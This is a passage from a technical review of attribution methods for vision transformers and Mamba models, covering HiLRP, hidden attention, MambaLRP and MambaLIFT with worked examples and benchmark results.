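Some of the relevance reaching a ViT's first layer belongs to the position vectors rather than the patch content. Ali and colleagues computed their totals there, with the two still mixed. *Revisiting LRP* separates them with the basic rule. If the patch contributes 3 to an embedding channel, the position vector contributes 1, and the channel's relevance is 8, the patch gets 6 and the position gets 2. A map that keeps only the patch's share no longer adds up to the total.

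Some transformers encode position by rotating the queries and keys in every layer. For these, the method gives each layer's rotation half the relevance of the rotated query and half the relevance of the rotated key. This works with AttnLRP but not with CP-LRP, which sends no relevance to queries and keys.

Adding positional relevance to AttnLRP raised mIoU against object masks by 1.3 to 3.1 points on three sizes of DeiT. On the largest, it also improved both masking tests for the predicted class. The area under the curve fell from 10.8 to 9.9 with the most relevant pixels masked first, and rose from 52.2 to 55.0 with the least relevant masked first. On the smallest, the least-relevant-first area improved from 43.8 to 50.1, but the most-relevant-first area worsened from 2.8 to 3.6.

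A high positional relevance value means that the model used a patch's location. Unlike ordinary relevance, it doesn't identify anything visible in the patch, because the position vector is the same for every image. The final maps add up only the positive values, to stop negative ones from cancelling positional evidence, so the heatmap does not sum to the class score even though the propagation rules conserve it.

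### Windowed and linear attention: HiLRP

AttnLRP has rules for a plain ViT. The benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues lists it as undefined on the same six transformers as rollout, because they use operations such as windows, patch merging or linear attention. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, argue that these models mostly rearrange the same few operations, so a rule for each operation is enough:

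| Operation | Examples | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map | Query, key and value projections; pooling | Divide by contribution, with the γ-rule |
| Product of two inputs | Attention weights times values; linear attention | Hold one factor constant and pass relevance through the other |
| Normalisation or gate | LayerNorm, softmax, the denominator in linear attention | Hold the denominator or gate constant |
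| Reindexing | Splitting into windows, shifting, concatenating | Move each relevance with its value |

If every step preserves the total relevance, so does the whole chain. Swin's patch merging, for example, concatenates four neighbouring tokens, normalises them and applies a linear map, so it needs no new rule. Swin's shifted windows only change the order of the tokens. A selective scan is not one of these four types, so it would need another rule.

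The experiments compared HiLRP with 14 other methods on ten pretrained models (two convolutional networks and eight transformers), but applied HiLRP only to the transformers. The main comparison used 100 images and recorded how often the brightest pixel fell on the object. Nishankar and colleagues also extended AttnLRP naively, using raw gradients wherever it had no rule, and measured how much of the class score reached the pixels, where a total of 1 means all of it.

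| Model | Naive AttnLRP: on object | Naive AttnLRP: total | HiLRP: on object | HiLRP: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 0.98 | 3.08 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.35 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.16 |

The naive extension's relevance summed to zero on four models and to three times the class score on Swin-B, but its most relevant pixel was still usually on the object. On Swin-B, this happened slightly more often than with HiLRP. The zero sums come from normalisation layers that have no relevance rule and so cancel relevance, as LayerNorm does. A layer can end up without a rule by accident, because a popular model library defines variants of the normalisation layers that bypass a fix applied to the standard version. HiLRP therefore checks for such layers and stops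 if it finds one.

HiLRP had the highest average score on the eight transformers, at 0.91, compared with 0.88 for naive AttnLRP and 0.87 for Grad-CAM. LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs for many masked copies of the image, was more consistent. Its scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.90, while HiLRP's ranged from 0.70 on the plain ViT to 0.98, although Nishankar and colleagues describe HiLRP as having the smallest spread. HiLRP's clearest advantage was on EfficientViT-B2, which uses linear attention. Its brightest pixel was on the object in 97% of images there, compared with 55% for Grad-CAM.

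Nishankar and colleagues also compared the maps with estimated Shapley values for image segments, using 50 images, because their perturbation metric was near zero for every method. The rank correlation with the Shapley values was 0.53 for HiLRP and 0.52 for Grad-CAM on a small Swin, 0.53 and 0.45 on PVT-v2, and 0.42 and 0.08 on EfficientViT-B2. Only the difference on EfficientViT-B2 was larger than the statistical uncertainty. Even HiLRP's best correlations, near 0.5, leave a lot of disagreement with the Shapley values.

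HiLRP's rules conserve relevance between tokens, but only part of the class score reaches the pixels. The totals in the table range from 13% of the score on EfficientViT-B1 to 77%, partly because of how the γ-rule acts in the patch embedding and early convolutions. Such maps are better than ones that total zero, but their values are not shares of the full class score.

HiLRP holds attention weights constant because, in an ablation, this kept 0.82 of the relevance, while AttnLRP's softmax rule kept 0.29. The choice reduced accuracy on the plain ViT, where the brightest pixel was on the object in 70% of images with HiLRP and 78% with AttnLRP. The theory also doesn't determine γ. On EfficientViT-B2, the total relevance grows sharply when γ is zero, so whether the map conserves relevance there depends on this setting. MobileViT-v2 falls outside the four operation types because it normalises over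 the entire image, which makes every location depend on every other. The test images show large, centred objects, and a fixed bright spot in the middle of the frame beat all the methods on two of the other localisation measures.

### What a correct total can establish

If a map is meant to break down the class score, its values must sum to that score, apart from a stated remainder. The naive AttnLRP maps fail this conservation requirement. Checking conservation is useful because it exposed an error that the localisation test missed.

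Requiring the patch relevances to add up to the class score imposes only one equation. With 196 patches, 195 relevances can take any values and the last one can make up the difference. Requiring the same total in every layer doesn't solve this, because a rule that always divides relevance equally among a layer's units conserves the total but produces the same flat map for every image.

LRP avoids the flat map by dividing relevance according to contributions, which in a linear layer equal the effects of removing the inputs. A product has no such natural division, since removing any factor removes everything. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, illustrate this with 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. Halving the relevance at each multiplication, as AttnLRP does, gives an answer that depends on which two numbers the computer multiplies first:

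| Method | 2 | 3 | 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving, computed as (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Halving, computed as 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Shapley values with a reference of zero | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Effect of setting each one to zero | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

The top three rows all conserve the total but split it differently. The bottom row does not conserve the total, although it correctly shows the effect of removing each factor.

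Shapley values determine a single allocation once someone has chosen a reference and decided which units count as inputs. They do this by adding requirements, such as equal shares for inputs with equal effects. Achtibat and colleagues proved that equal shares are the Shapley values of a single product, which supports AttnLRP's rule of giving each factor half the relevance at each step. However, the table shows that applying this rule twice does not give the Shapley values of the whole product.

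The order of multiplication matters in practice for linear attention, which can multiply keys by values before multiplying by the queries without changing the output. If each multiplication splits relevance equally between its two factors, the queries get half of the relevance in this order, but a quarter when queries and keys are multiplied first. You et al. confirmed on a small linear-attention model for handwritten digits that the two orders give different relevance maps.

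Choosing between conserving rules therefore requires evidence from outside the rules, and that evidence can depend on the test. You et al. compared relevances on BERT with the effect of removing one word at a time. CP-LRP agreed with these effects better than AttnLRP, although AttnLRP does better in tests that remove or add many words in sequence. Holding the attention weights constant helped most in the middle and late layers, while AttnLRP's way of dividing the product could be better in the early layers.

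## The attention matrix implied by a Mamba layer

Attention maps, rollout and their class-specific versions start from a token-to-token matrix. A selective scan never forms such a matrix, but its output at each token is a weighted sum of the tokens it has visited so far. In *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, Ali and colleagues derived these weights, which make up the layer's hidden attention.

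### Unrolling the scan

For one embedding channel, the scan computes hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ and yₜ = Cₜhₜ, starting from an empty state. Substituting each state into the next gives

h₁ = B₁x₁
h₂ = A₂B₁x₁ + B₂x₂
h₃ = A₃A₂B₁x₁ + A₃B₂x₂ + B₃x₃

Multiplying h₃ by C₃ gives the output at token 3, so each token's weight is the product in front of its x. In general, token j has the following weight in output i:

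αᵢⱼ = Cᵢ (Aᵢ · … · Aⱼ₊₁) Bⱼ for j ≤ i, and 0 for j > i

Bⱼ sets how strongly token j enters the state, the A factors set how much of it survives the later steps, and Cᵢ sets how the output reads the state. As an example, take a state that is a single number, with A₂ = 0.9, A₃ = 0.5, B = (1, 0.2, 1) and C₃ = 1:

| Token | Calculation | Weight in output 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 | 0.45 |
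| 2 | 1 × 0.5 × 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 1 × 1 | 1 |

If the token values are 2, 10 and 1, the weighted sum is 0.9 + 1 + 1 = 2.9. The recurrence gives the same result, with the state going from 2 to 3.8 to 2.9. Vim's state has 16 numbers that decay at different rates, so each of its weights is a sum of 16 such products.

The matrix reproduces the scan exactly, but only for the image it was computed from, because the model computes A, B and C from the tokens. A token can therefore change the weights of earlier tokens. If A₂ were 0.1 and nothing else changed, token 1's weight would fall from 0.45 to 0.05, while token 2's own weight would stay at 0.1.

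Ali and colleagues prove that a scan can count the 1s in an unbroken run up to the current position, which a single attention head working on single numbers cannot do. A simplified layer that allows any value of A solves this task with Aₜ = xₜ and B = C = 1. For the sequence 1, 1, 0, 1, the last output is 1 and its hidden attention weights are 0, 0, 1, 1. Changing the third token to 1 raises the last output to 4. Yet that token contributes 1 × 0 = 0 to the original output, and its entry in the matrix doesn't show that it reduced the first two tokens' weights to 0.

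### How it differs from softmax attention

The matrix from one scan is causal, so a token has no weight in the outputs before it. Vim's backward scan fills in the other half of the matrix. The weights can be negative because B and C come from linear maps, and a row need not sum to one because there is no softmax. The weights in the example sum to 1.55, so they can't be read as proportions. Ali and colleagues classify the scan as a variant of causal linear attention.

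The scale and sign of the hidden attention weights are partly arbitrary. In a Vim block, the scan also adds a multiple of each token's own value to its output. Multiplying both B and that added term by 10, then dividing the block's output matrix by 10, leaves every prediction unchanged but makes every hidden attention weight ten times as large. Using −1 instead of 10 flips every sign, so two Vims that always make the same predictions can have opposite hidden attention, and a negative weight is not evidence against a class. This kind of rescaling does not change softmax weights.

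A Mamba layer also has far more matrices than a transformer layer. Each embedding channel has its own, so a block of Vim-Tiny has 384 for each scan direction, while a layer of DeiT-Tiny has three, one for each head. Over all 24 blocks and both directions, Vim-Tiny produces 18,432 matrices for one image. All channels of a scan share the same B and C vectors before the step size scales B, and they differ only in their step sizes and decay rates, so Ali and colleagues expect the channels' maps to follow a common pattern.

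Writing out the full matrices gives up the scan's main advantage, its linear scaling with the number of tokens. For an image with 6,084 tokens, one matrix has 37 million entries, and the matrices for all 384 channels of a single scan have 14 billion. Adding each channel's matrix to a running average saves memory because the matrices don't all have to be stored at once. Computing only the class token's row takes much less work, because each product of A factors can reuse the previous one.

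### What the average over channels hides

There are too many matrices to inspect (18,432), so Ali and colleagues average them over the channels. Averaging attention heads in a ViT can dilute a strong weight, but Mamba's weights are signed, so averaging can cancel them completely. Suppose a patch has a weight of +0.6 in one channel and −0.6 in another, and its values there are 2 and −1. The patch adds 1.2 to the first channel's output and 0.6 to the second's, but its average weight is zero, the same as for a patch that contributes nothing.

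Ali and colleagues tried other ways to combine the channels and compared the resulting rollout maps with the object masks of ImageNet-Segmentation. The mean gave the highest mIoU, 51.5, followed by the product over channels at 50.5, the maximum at 48.7 and the minimum at 34.7. Discarding the smallest weights before rollout did not help. These results favor the mean over those alternatives, but they don't measure how much positive and negative weights cancel when averaged. Averaging the absolute weights would avoid the cancellation but would discard the signs. The comparison used only overlap with objects, so it doesn't show which method best reflects what Vim used.

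### Mamba rollout and Mamba-Attribution

Mamba's version of rollout adds the two scan directions, averages over the D channels, adds the identity matrix for the skip connection and multiplies over all L layers:

Ãₗ = I + mean_d(αₗ,d),  R = Ã_L · … · Ã₂ · Ã₁

The map is the class token's row of R. The method doesn't halve the sum or rescale the rows, so the row (0.45, 0.1, 1) from the example becomes (0.45, 0.1, 2). In a transformer, rollout gives the skip connection a fixed share of one half, but here its share depends on the size of the hidden attention weights, whose scale is arbitrary.

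The class-specific version, Mamba-Attribution, adapts the method from *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, which multiplies each attention weight's relevance by its gradient. Ali and colleagues replaced the relevance with the hidden attention itself because this gave better maps. They also took the gradient of the class score with respect to the block's output, ŷ, so that it would reflect the output gate as well as the scan:

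Ãₗ = I + (mean_d(∇ŷₗ,d) ⊙ mean_d(αₗ,d))⁺

This gradient has one value for each token and channel, whereas a gradient with respect to the matrix would have one for every pair of tokens. The transformer method multiplies weights by gradients and removes negative products within each head before averaging, but Mamba-Attribution averages the weights and gradients over channels before multiplying them. For example, if two channels have weights of 0.6 and −0.6 and gradients of 1 and −1, multiplying first gives 0.6 in both channels and an average of 0.6, while averaging first gives 0 × 0 = 0.

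Setting negative values to zero raised mIoU to 54.2, from 48.7 with the signs kept. Taking absolute values gave 48.2, but in this formula that step comes after the averaging, so it cannot undo any cancellation between channels.

### Results on Vim and DeiT

Ali and colleagues tested three kinds of map on small versions of Vim and DeiT. The attention map is an average over all layers, which worked best. These are the areas from the deletion test on ImageNet, where lower is better with the most relevant pixels masked first and higher is better with the least relevant masked first:

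| Map | Most relevant first, Vim | Most relevant first, DeiT | Least relevant first, Vim | Least relevant first, DeiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 17.3 | 20.7 | 34.0 | 40.8 |
| Rollout | 18.8 | 20.6 | 41.9 | 43.5 |
| Class-specific attribution | 16.6 | 15.4 | 39.6 | 48.1 |

The comparison with object masks gave these results, where higher is better throughout:

| Map | Pixel accuracy, Vim | Pixel accuracy, DeiT | Average precision, Vim | Average precision, DeiT | mIoU, Vim | mIoU, DeiT |
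|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 67.6 | 59.7 | 74.9 | 77.3 | 45.1 | 36.9 |
| Rollout | 71.0 | 66.8 | 80.8 | 80.3 | 51.5 | 47.9 |
| Class-specific attribution | 74.7 | 79.3 | 81.7 | 84.9 | 54.2 | 60.6 |

Vim's rollout maps matched the objects better than the transformer's on all three measures, and its attention maps did so on two. The transformer's class-specific maps were better on every measure in both tables. Ali and colleagues warn against concluding from such figures that one model is more explainable than the other. Vim's attention and rollout maps give a smaller area in both deletion orders, although a smaller area is better in only one of them. Ali and colleagues suggest that Vim may be more sensitive to blacked-out patches, and propose repeating the test with blurred ones.

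Comparing attribution methods within each model is safer than comparing the models. In DeiT, moving from rollout to class-specific attribution improved the areas under both deletion curves. In Vim, it improved the area for the most relevant pixels but worsened the area for the least relevant, which fell from 41.9 to 39.6. One reason may be that the method averages away the channels' signs before using the gradient. The maps also depend on the class token's position, since patches near it in the sequence tend to get larger weights.

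The main figures did not change between the 2024 preprint and the version published at the ACL conference in 2025. The published version adds the tests of averaging and clamping, and a comparison with a relevance-based method that reached an mIoU of 50.0 on Vim. One sentence in the published version also puts Mamba ahead on attribution, which contradicts the paper's table. The preprint by Ali and colleagues described that result correctly.

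### Adding the convolution and the gate

Hidden attention covers only the scan. It leaves out the short convolution before the scan, the activation function SiLU that follows the convolution, and the output gate. Zimerman, Ali and Wolf (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, wrote all four steps as one matrix per channel:

H = G α S M

M holds the convolution's filter, with one shifted copy in each row. G is a diagonal matrix of the gate's multipliers. SiLU(x) equals x times sigmoid(x), so S is a diagonal matrix of the sigmoid factors for the current image. The formulation leaves out biases and the linear maps that mix channels.

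The convolution can change which token ranks higher. Suppose it replaces each token with 0.6 times itself plus 0.4 times the previous token, and ignore SiLU and the gate. The weights of 0.45, 0.1 and 1 for the last output become

- token 1: 0.45 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.31
- token 2: 0.1 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.4 = 0.46
- token 3: 1 × 0.6 = 0.6

Token 2 now ranks above token 1 because some of token 2's content reaches the scan through token 3. The gate multiplies a whole row of one channel's matrix, so it can't change the ranking within that row. It affects the map through the average over channels, where a channel with a gate near zero contributes little.

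Using H in place of the scan's matrix improved every map of Vim. For class-specific attribution, the area fell from 16.6 to 11.4 when the most relevant pixels were masked first, and rose from 39.6 to 51.3 when the least relevant were masked first. For rollout, the corresponding changes were from 18.8 to 12.8 and from 41.9 to 50.0. Vim's sensitivity to black patches cannot explain these gains, because both deletion orders improved on the same model. The gains are good evidence that the scan-only matrix omits much of what a Vim block does. The mIoU of class-specific attribution also rose from 54.2 to 62.5, above DeiT's 60.6, although the warning about comparing models applies here.

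Zimerman and colleagues then removed components of H one at a time:

| Components in the matrix | mIoU |
|---|---|
| All | 62.5 |
| Without SiLU | 62.4 |
| Without the gate | 55.8 |
| Without the convolution | 50.6 |
| Scan only | 53.2 |

Adding the gate to the scan alone lowered mIoU, and the gate helped only when the convolution was also included. The convolution smooths the matrices, and a smoother map may fit solid object masks better whether or not it is more faithful. Zimerman and colleagues evaluated this ablation only against masks, so it doesn't show how much each component contributed to the better deletion results.

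The same approach covers Mamba-2, a later version that groups channels into heads and normalises after the gate, as well as the recurrent language models Griffin and RWKV. In all of these models, each channel still has its own matrix, so making one map means averaging signed weights.

### LaTIM: keeping the channels together

Pitorro and Treviso (2025), in *LATIM*, avoid that average by keeping each token's contribution as a vector over all channels. They pass the vector through the gate and the block's output matrix W, and only then reduce it to a number:

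Tᵢ(xⱼ) = Wᵀ (gᵢ ⊙ uᵢⱼ),  score = ‖Tᵢ(xⱼ)‖

Here uᵢⱼ is what token j adds to the scan's output at token i, and gᵢ is the gate. The patch with weights of +0.6 and −0.6 added 1.2 and 0.6 to the two channels. If the gate and the output matrix leave these values unchanged, the patch's score is the length of the vector (1.2, 0.6), which is 1.34, whereas its average weight is zero. This score extends the weighted norms that Kobayashi and colleagues proposed for transformers to Mamba. Like those norms, the score has no sign and doesn't depend on the class. A variant multiplies the vector by the output weights of a chosen word, which gives a signed score for that word.

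SiLU makes it difficult to split the output exactly among tokens because the convolution has already added several of them together. If two tokens contribute 2 and −1, SiLU turns their sum into 0.73, but applying it to each separately gives 1.76 and −0.27, a total of 1.49. Pitorro and Treviso accept this error because applying SiLU separately was more accurate than the other approximations they tried. Treating the sigmoid factor as a constant, as the unified formulation does, would give 1.46 and −0.73, which sum to the correct 0.73.

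They also trained a version of Mamba-2 without the activation, which makes the split exact. Translations were about as good without the activation as with it (83.3 against 83.4 on a standard quality score), and the maps matched word alignments about equally well (error rates of 0.46 and 0.47). The approximation therefore did little harm on this task, even though its error grew from 0.21 in the first third of the layers to 0.57 in the last third.

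Pitorro and Treviso tested LaTIM only on language. In one experiment, small models learned to repeat a string of 50 tokens, so the source of each copied token was known. They measured how well each method separated the correct token pairs from the rest, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. On Mamba-2, hidden attention scored 0.79 and LaTIM scored 0.98. On the original Mamba, which Vim builds on, the scores were closer, at 0.84 for hidden attention and 0.88 for LaTIM.

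The difference on the original Mamba was much larger in German-to-English translation. On the smaller model, the error rate against human alignments was 0.84 for hidden attention and 0.46 for LaTIM, using each method's best layer. Human alignments show which words correspond, and these are not always the words the model used.

LaTIM also helped diagnose a model's errors. Pitorro and Treviso hid two numbers in a long text and asked Mamba-2 models for one of them. A model with 370 million parameters was right 65% of the time when the requested number came first and 47% when it came second. The maps showed more focus on the first number throughout. For images, LaTIM would need to combine Vim's two scans, and a class-specific map would need the classifier's weights instead of the weights for a word.

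### Comparing feature maps across three kinds of layer

In *RNN as Linear Transformer*, Yang and colleagues compared softmax attention, linear attention and Mamba-2 by the maximum rank (number of linearly independent rows) of off-diagonal blocks in the token-to-token matrix. For blocks of 256 tokens, they give a maximum of 256 for softmax attention and 64 for linear attention with queries of width 64. For Mamba-2 with a state of 64 numbers, they give a limit of 64 times the rank of the block of decay factors, and they take this limit to be higher than linear attention's.

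That last step doesn't follow from their formula. In Mamba-2, each A is a single number, so the decay from token j to token i is the decay from j to the edge of the block times the decay from there to i. A table of such products has rank one, so Mamba-2's limit is also 64. A larger state would raise this limit, and Yang and colleagues note that Mamba can enlarge its state efficiently. A class-token map uses only one row of the matrix, and the matrix's rank doesn't show whether that row highlights the object.

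The evidence for the ranking is therefore only experimental. Yang and colleagues trained base-sized softmax attention, Mamba and linear attention models with DINO. Softmax attention's feature maps matched object masks best, followed closely by Mamba's and then linear attention's. A linear classifier trained on the frozen features reached 78.2% accuracy on ImageNet with softmax attention, 78.1% with Mamba and 74.7% with linear attention. Linear attention's lower accuracy may partly explain its poor maps, but accuracy does not explain the gap between softmax attention and Mamba.

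The feature maps show how similar the class token is to each patch token, so they can be computed the same way for all three models, without a hidden attention matrix. This makes the comparison fairer than one between two attribution methods, but it also means the comparison doesn't test hidden attention. A patch token can resemble the class token because both received the same information from elsewhere in the image, even if neither received any from the other.

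## Tracing relevance through the selective scan

Hidden attention treats a scan's A, B and C as fixed numbers, although Mamba computes them from the tokens. In the earlier counting example with the sequence 1, 1, 0, 1, it therefore gives the third token a contribution of 0, even though that token reset the count to zero.

A token affects the class score through its content and through selection, which is its role in setting A, B and C. A method that divides up the score therefore needs a rule for splitting credit between the two. *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) extends layer-wise relevance propagation to Mamba and, within the scan, gives all the credit to content. *MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026) credits both but requires a reference image.

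### Where a Mamba block changes the total

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues began with gradient times input and checked which steps change the total relevance. They handled normalisation as in transformers, by treating the normaliser as a constant. That left the SiLU activation, the scan and the output gate to address.

For an input of 2, SiLU outputs 1.76, but gradient times input assigns the input a relevance of 2.18 because raising the input also raises the sigmoid factor. Treating that factor as a constant reduces the relevance to 1.76.

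The scan has a similar problem because its parameters depend on the tokens. In the earlier three-token example, the tokens contribute 0.9, 1 and 1 to an output of 2.9, and the last token has a value of 1 and a B of 1. Suppose the model sets this B equal to the token's value. The output then contains the square of that value, which has a gradient of 2. Gradient times input therefore assigns 2 to the last token, and the total rises to 3.9. MambaLRP treats A, B and C as constants during the backward pass, which brings the total back to 2.9.

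The output gate multiplies the scan's output by a number that the block computes from the same token. If the scan outputs 2 and the gate value is 3, the product is 6. Gradient times input assigns 2 × 3 = 6 to each factor, for a total of 12. MambaLRP uses the half rule, which assigns 3 to each factor and keeps the total at 6. AttnLRP splits relevance in the same way between an attention weight and the value it multiplies.

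As with CP-LRP, the code only has to stop gradients in the right places, so an explanation takes one forward and one backward pass. On a Mamba language model with 130 million parameters, an explanation took 0.03 seconds, about the same as plain gradient times input, while integrated gradients took almost a second. The relevance totals still differ slightly from the class score because of bias terms.

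### Why the scan and the gate follow different rules

With A, B and C held constant, the scan is linear, and each token's relevance is its hidden attention weight times its value. MambaLRP therefore makes the same assumption inside the scan as hidden attention does. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* proves more generally that when gradient times input treats one factor of a product as a constant, that factor gets zero relevance and the other gets all of it. *READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) also fixes the scan's parameters once the input is given.

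MambaLRP improves on hidden attention in how it handles the steps around the scan. It keeps each embedding channel and its sign separate, so a patch with weights of +0.6 and −0.6 in two channels isn't averaged to zero. It also carries the class score through the gates, convolutions and linear maps, which hidden attention's matrix omits because it covers only the scan.

As an alternative, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues applied the scan's rule to the output gate, treating the gate as constant and assigning all the relevance to the scan's output. On Vim-S, the small version of Vim, this lowered faithfulness from 4.715 to 3.592 (higher is better). They did not try the reverse, treating the scan's output as constant, because it would cut off the branch that carries information between distant tokens.

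This result is the opposite of an earlier finding for LSTMs, which also multiply a signal by a gate. In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019) removed up to five words from film-review sentences in order of relevance. Giving all the relevance to the signal was among the best methods, while the half rule did little better than a random order.

The difference probably comes from the gates. An LSTM gate is a sigmoid, which approaches zero but never reaches it, so the product is zero only when the signal is zero. Arras and colleagues used this to justify assigning all the relevance to the signal. Mamba's output gate is a SiLU, which is zero when its input is zero and can grow without limit. It behaves more like a second signal, so their argument no longer favours either factor. B and C in the scan come from linear maps, so they can be zero too. By this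 reasoning they should also receive some of the relevance, but MambaLRP assigns them none.

### MambaLRP on Vim

To measure faithfulness, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues replaced pixels of ImageNet photographs with the average colour, 10% at a time, and tracked the predicted class's score. Each faithfulness score is the area between the curves for the two removal orders, as in the AttnLRP results, and a random order scores about zero.

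| Method on Vim-S | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Gradient times input | −0.018 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.217 |
| Mamba rollout | 2.427 |
| LRP with only normalisation repaired | 2.548 |
| Mamba-Attribution | 2.676 |
| MambaLRP | 4.715 |

The lead over Mamba-Attribution is large, but that baseline's matrix covers only the scan. The comparison leaves out the stronger version by Zimerman and colleagues, which also includes the convolution and the gate.

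Removing one rule at a time lowered the score to 4.618 without the SiLU rule, 4.022 without the gate rule and 0.144 without the scan rule. LRP with none of the three rules scored 2.548, so applying the SiLU and gate rules without the scan rule evidently produced a worse map than applying none of them. The drop to 0.144 therefore does not measure how much the scan rule adds by itself.

The γ-rule, which accounted for most of AttnLRP's gain on a ViT, hardly helped on Vim. Using it only in the convolutions gave a score of 4.715, compared with 4.684 without it. Using it in the linear projections as well lowered the score to 4.196.

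In one photograph, the MambaLRP map highlighted a Chinese watermark that the other methods missed or showed only in part. A watermark is not part of the object, so Vim may have learned a shortcut from its training images. This inference is based on the heatmap, and erasing the watermark and running Vim again would test it directly.

Tests by other groups have given mixed results. On three video datasets, Trędowicz and colleagues found that MambaLRP ranked image regions more faithfully than any other method they tried, including their own. But when Pitorro and Treviso tested it on string copying with the original Mamba, it scored 0.40, which is below chance and far below hidden attention.

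Part of that failure may come from how the task is scored, since only the source of each copied token counts as correct. When Rezaei Jafari and colleagues had a Mamba model retrieve a passkey from a long text, MambaLRP usually gave the most relevance to the token just before the one the model was generating, and the second most to the evidence for the passkey. The preceding token can help the model track its position in the string, but the copying test counts relevance on it as a mistake even if the model used it.

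### MambaLIFT: splitting a change between its causes

Kakati and Puhan built on DeepLIFT, a method from 2017 that explains a difference between two outputs. MambaLIFT runs the same VMamba on the photograph x and on a reference x⁰, and divides the difference in class score,

f(x) − f(x⁰),

among the pixels. At each step it compares the two runs. A fixed bias is the same in both, so it cancels and absorbs no relevance. For an activation function, the method uses the change in output divided by the change in input in place of the gradient. This also deals with saturation: in the earlier example of a flattened "cat" score, the patch gets the full score of 1, as it does with integrated gradients.

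Products need a rule for sharing. Suppose a goes from 1 in the reference run to 2 in the actual run, and b goes from 2 to 3. Their product goes from 2 to 6, a change of 4. This change has three parts:

- a changes alone: 1 × 2 = 2
- b changes alone: 1 × 1 = 1
- both change together: 1 × 1 = 1

MambaLIFT divides the joint part equally, so a gets 2.5 and b gets 1.5. These are also the Shapley values of the product. Changing a first adds 2 and changing it second adds 3, for an average of 2.5.

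If a is B and b is the token's value, MambaLIFT assigns 2.5 to selection and 1.5 to content. With no reference, MambaLRP would assign the entire product, 6, to content.

Each token adds to the state the product of its step size, B vector and value. Splitting this product two factors at a time would make the result depend on how the factors are grouped, as it did for 2 × 3 × 4 with AttnLRP's halving. MambaLIFT uses a three-way rule that gives each factor its own part, half of every part it shares with one other factor and a third of the part all three share. These shares are the Shapley values of the whole product, so they don't depend on the order of multiplication.

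Dividing credit between B and content has a limited effect on the heatmap, because both belong to the same token. The decay factor A matters more, because it is set by one token but multiplies a state built from earlier tokens. In the earlier scan, the state before token 3 is 3.8, and A₃ = 0.5 reduces it to 1.9. If A, B and C are treated as constants, all 1.9 goes to tokens 1 and 2. Suppose instead that the reference run had a state of 0 and an A₃ of 0.9. The joint part is then (0.5 − 0.9) × 3.8 = −1.52. Half of it, −0.76, goes to token 3 because its A₃ erases more of the state than the reference value would, and the earlier tokens get 3.42 − 0.76 = 2.66. The total is still 1.9, but the map now shows that token 3 lowered the score.

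MambaLIFT applies such rules at every step of the scan in all four directions, including the multiplication by C. It can also calculate how much of the score difference passed through selection, through content in the state, or around the scan.

### Results on VMamba

Kakati and Puhan tested the method on two sizes of VMamba, the tiny VMamba-T and the larger VMamba-B. They chose the settings on 1,000 ImageNet images with VMamba-T and measured faithfulness on 1,000 others, with the same kind of score as for Vim. The final version averages the maps from four references made of random noise. These are the results with pixels replaced by the average colour:

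| Method | VMamba-T | VMamba-B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.12 | −0.06 |
| Integrated gradients, average-colour reference | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Integrated gradients, same four noise references | 2.54 | 2.68 |
| MambaLRP | 3.88 | 3.72 |
| MambaLIFT | 4.16 | 3.81 |

MambaLIFT beat MambaLRP by 0.28 on the small model and by 0.09 on the larger one, and both differences are statistically clear. On VMamba-B, the whole gain came from removing the most relevant pixels first. MambaLRP was slightly better when the least relevant pixels were removed first.

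Most of MambaLIFT's advantage over MambaLRP disappeared when Kakati and Puhan blurred the pixels instead of replacing them with the average colour. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 0.003 to 0.118 on VMamba-T, where they describe MambaLIFT as no worse than MambaLRP, and from −0.029 to 0.087 on VMamba-B, where they describe the two as equivalent. Both tests used the same maps, so the larger lead in the average-colour test depended on how that test removed the pixels.

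The tuning results also suggest that MambaLIFT's advantage does not come mainly from crediting selection. With the best γ for each method, MambaLIFT scored higher than MambaLRP only when it used the four noise images as references (4.10 against 3.85). It scored 3.83 with an average-colour reference and 3.74 with a blurred one. The γ-rule mattered far more here than on Vim. Without it, MambaLRP fell to 1.89 and MambaLIFT with noise references fell to 2.79. Kakati and Puhan did not run the deletion test on a version of MambaLIFT that holds A, B and C constant, which would have measured the value of crediting selection.

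The score ranks pixels by the absolute value of their relevance, so it groups strong evidence against the class with strong evidence for it and does not test whether the signs are right. MambaLIFT took about 3 seconds per image on VMamba-T, compared with 0.06 seconds for MambaLRP, partly because it ran in double precision. The results may not carry over to Vim, which has an output gate and a state of 16 numbers per embedding channel, because both VMamba models lack the gate and keep only one number per channel.

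### Exact totals and different maps

MambaLIFT's relevances sum to the score difference with a typical error of about one part in ten million. On the same VMamba-T, MambaLRP's total missed the class score by a median of 31%. VMamba has more biases and additive shifts than Vim, and these absorb relevance in MambaLRP but cancel in MambaLIFT. The exact total made little difference in the deletion test, where the two methods had similar faithfulness.

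An exact total doesn't even guarantee correct code. Kakati and Puhan planted four bugs in their program to test their checks. One bug, a wrong SiLU slope for values that are the same in both runs, left the total exact, and only a separate comparison with the gradient revealed it.

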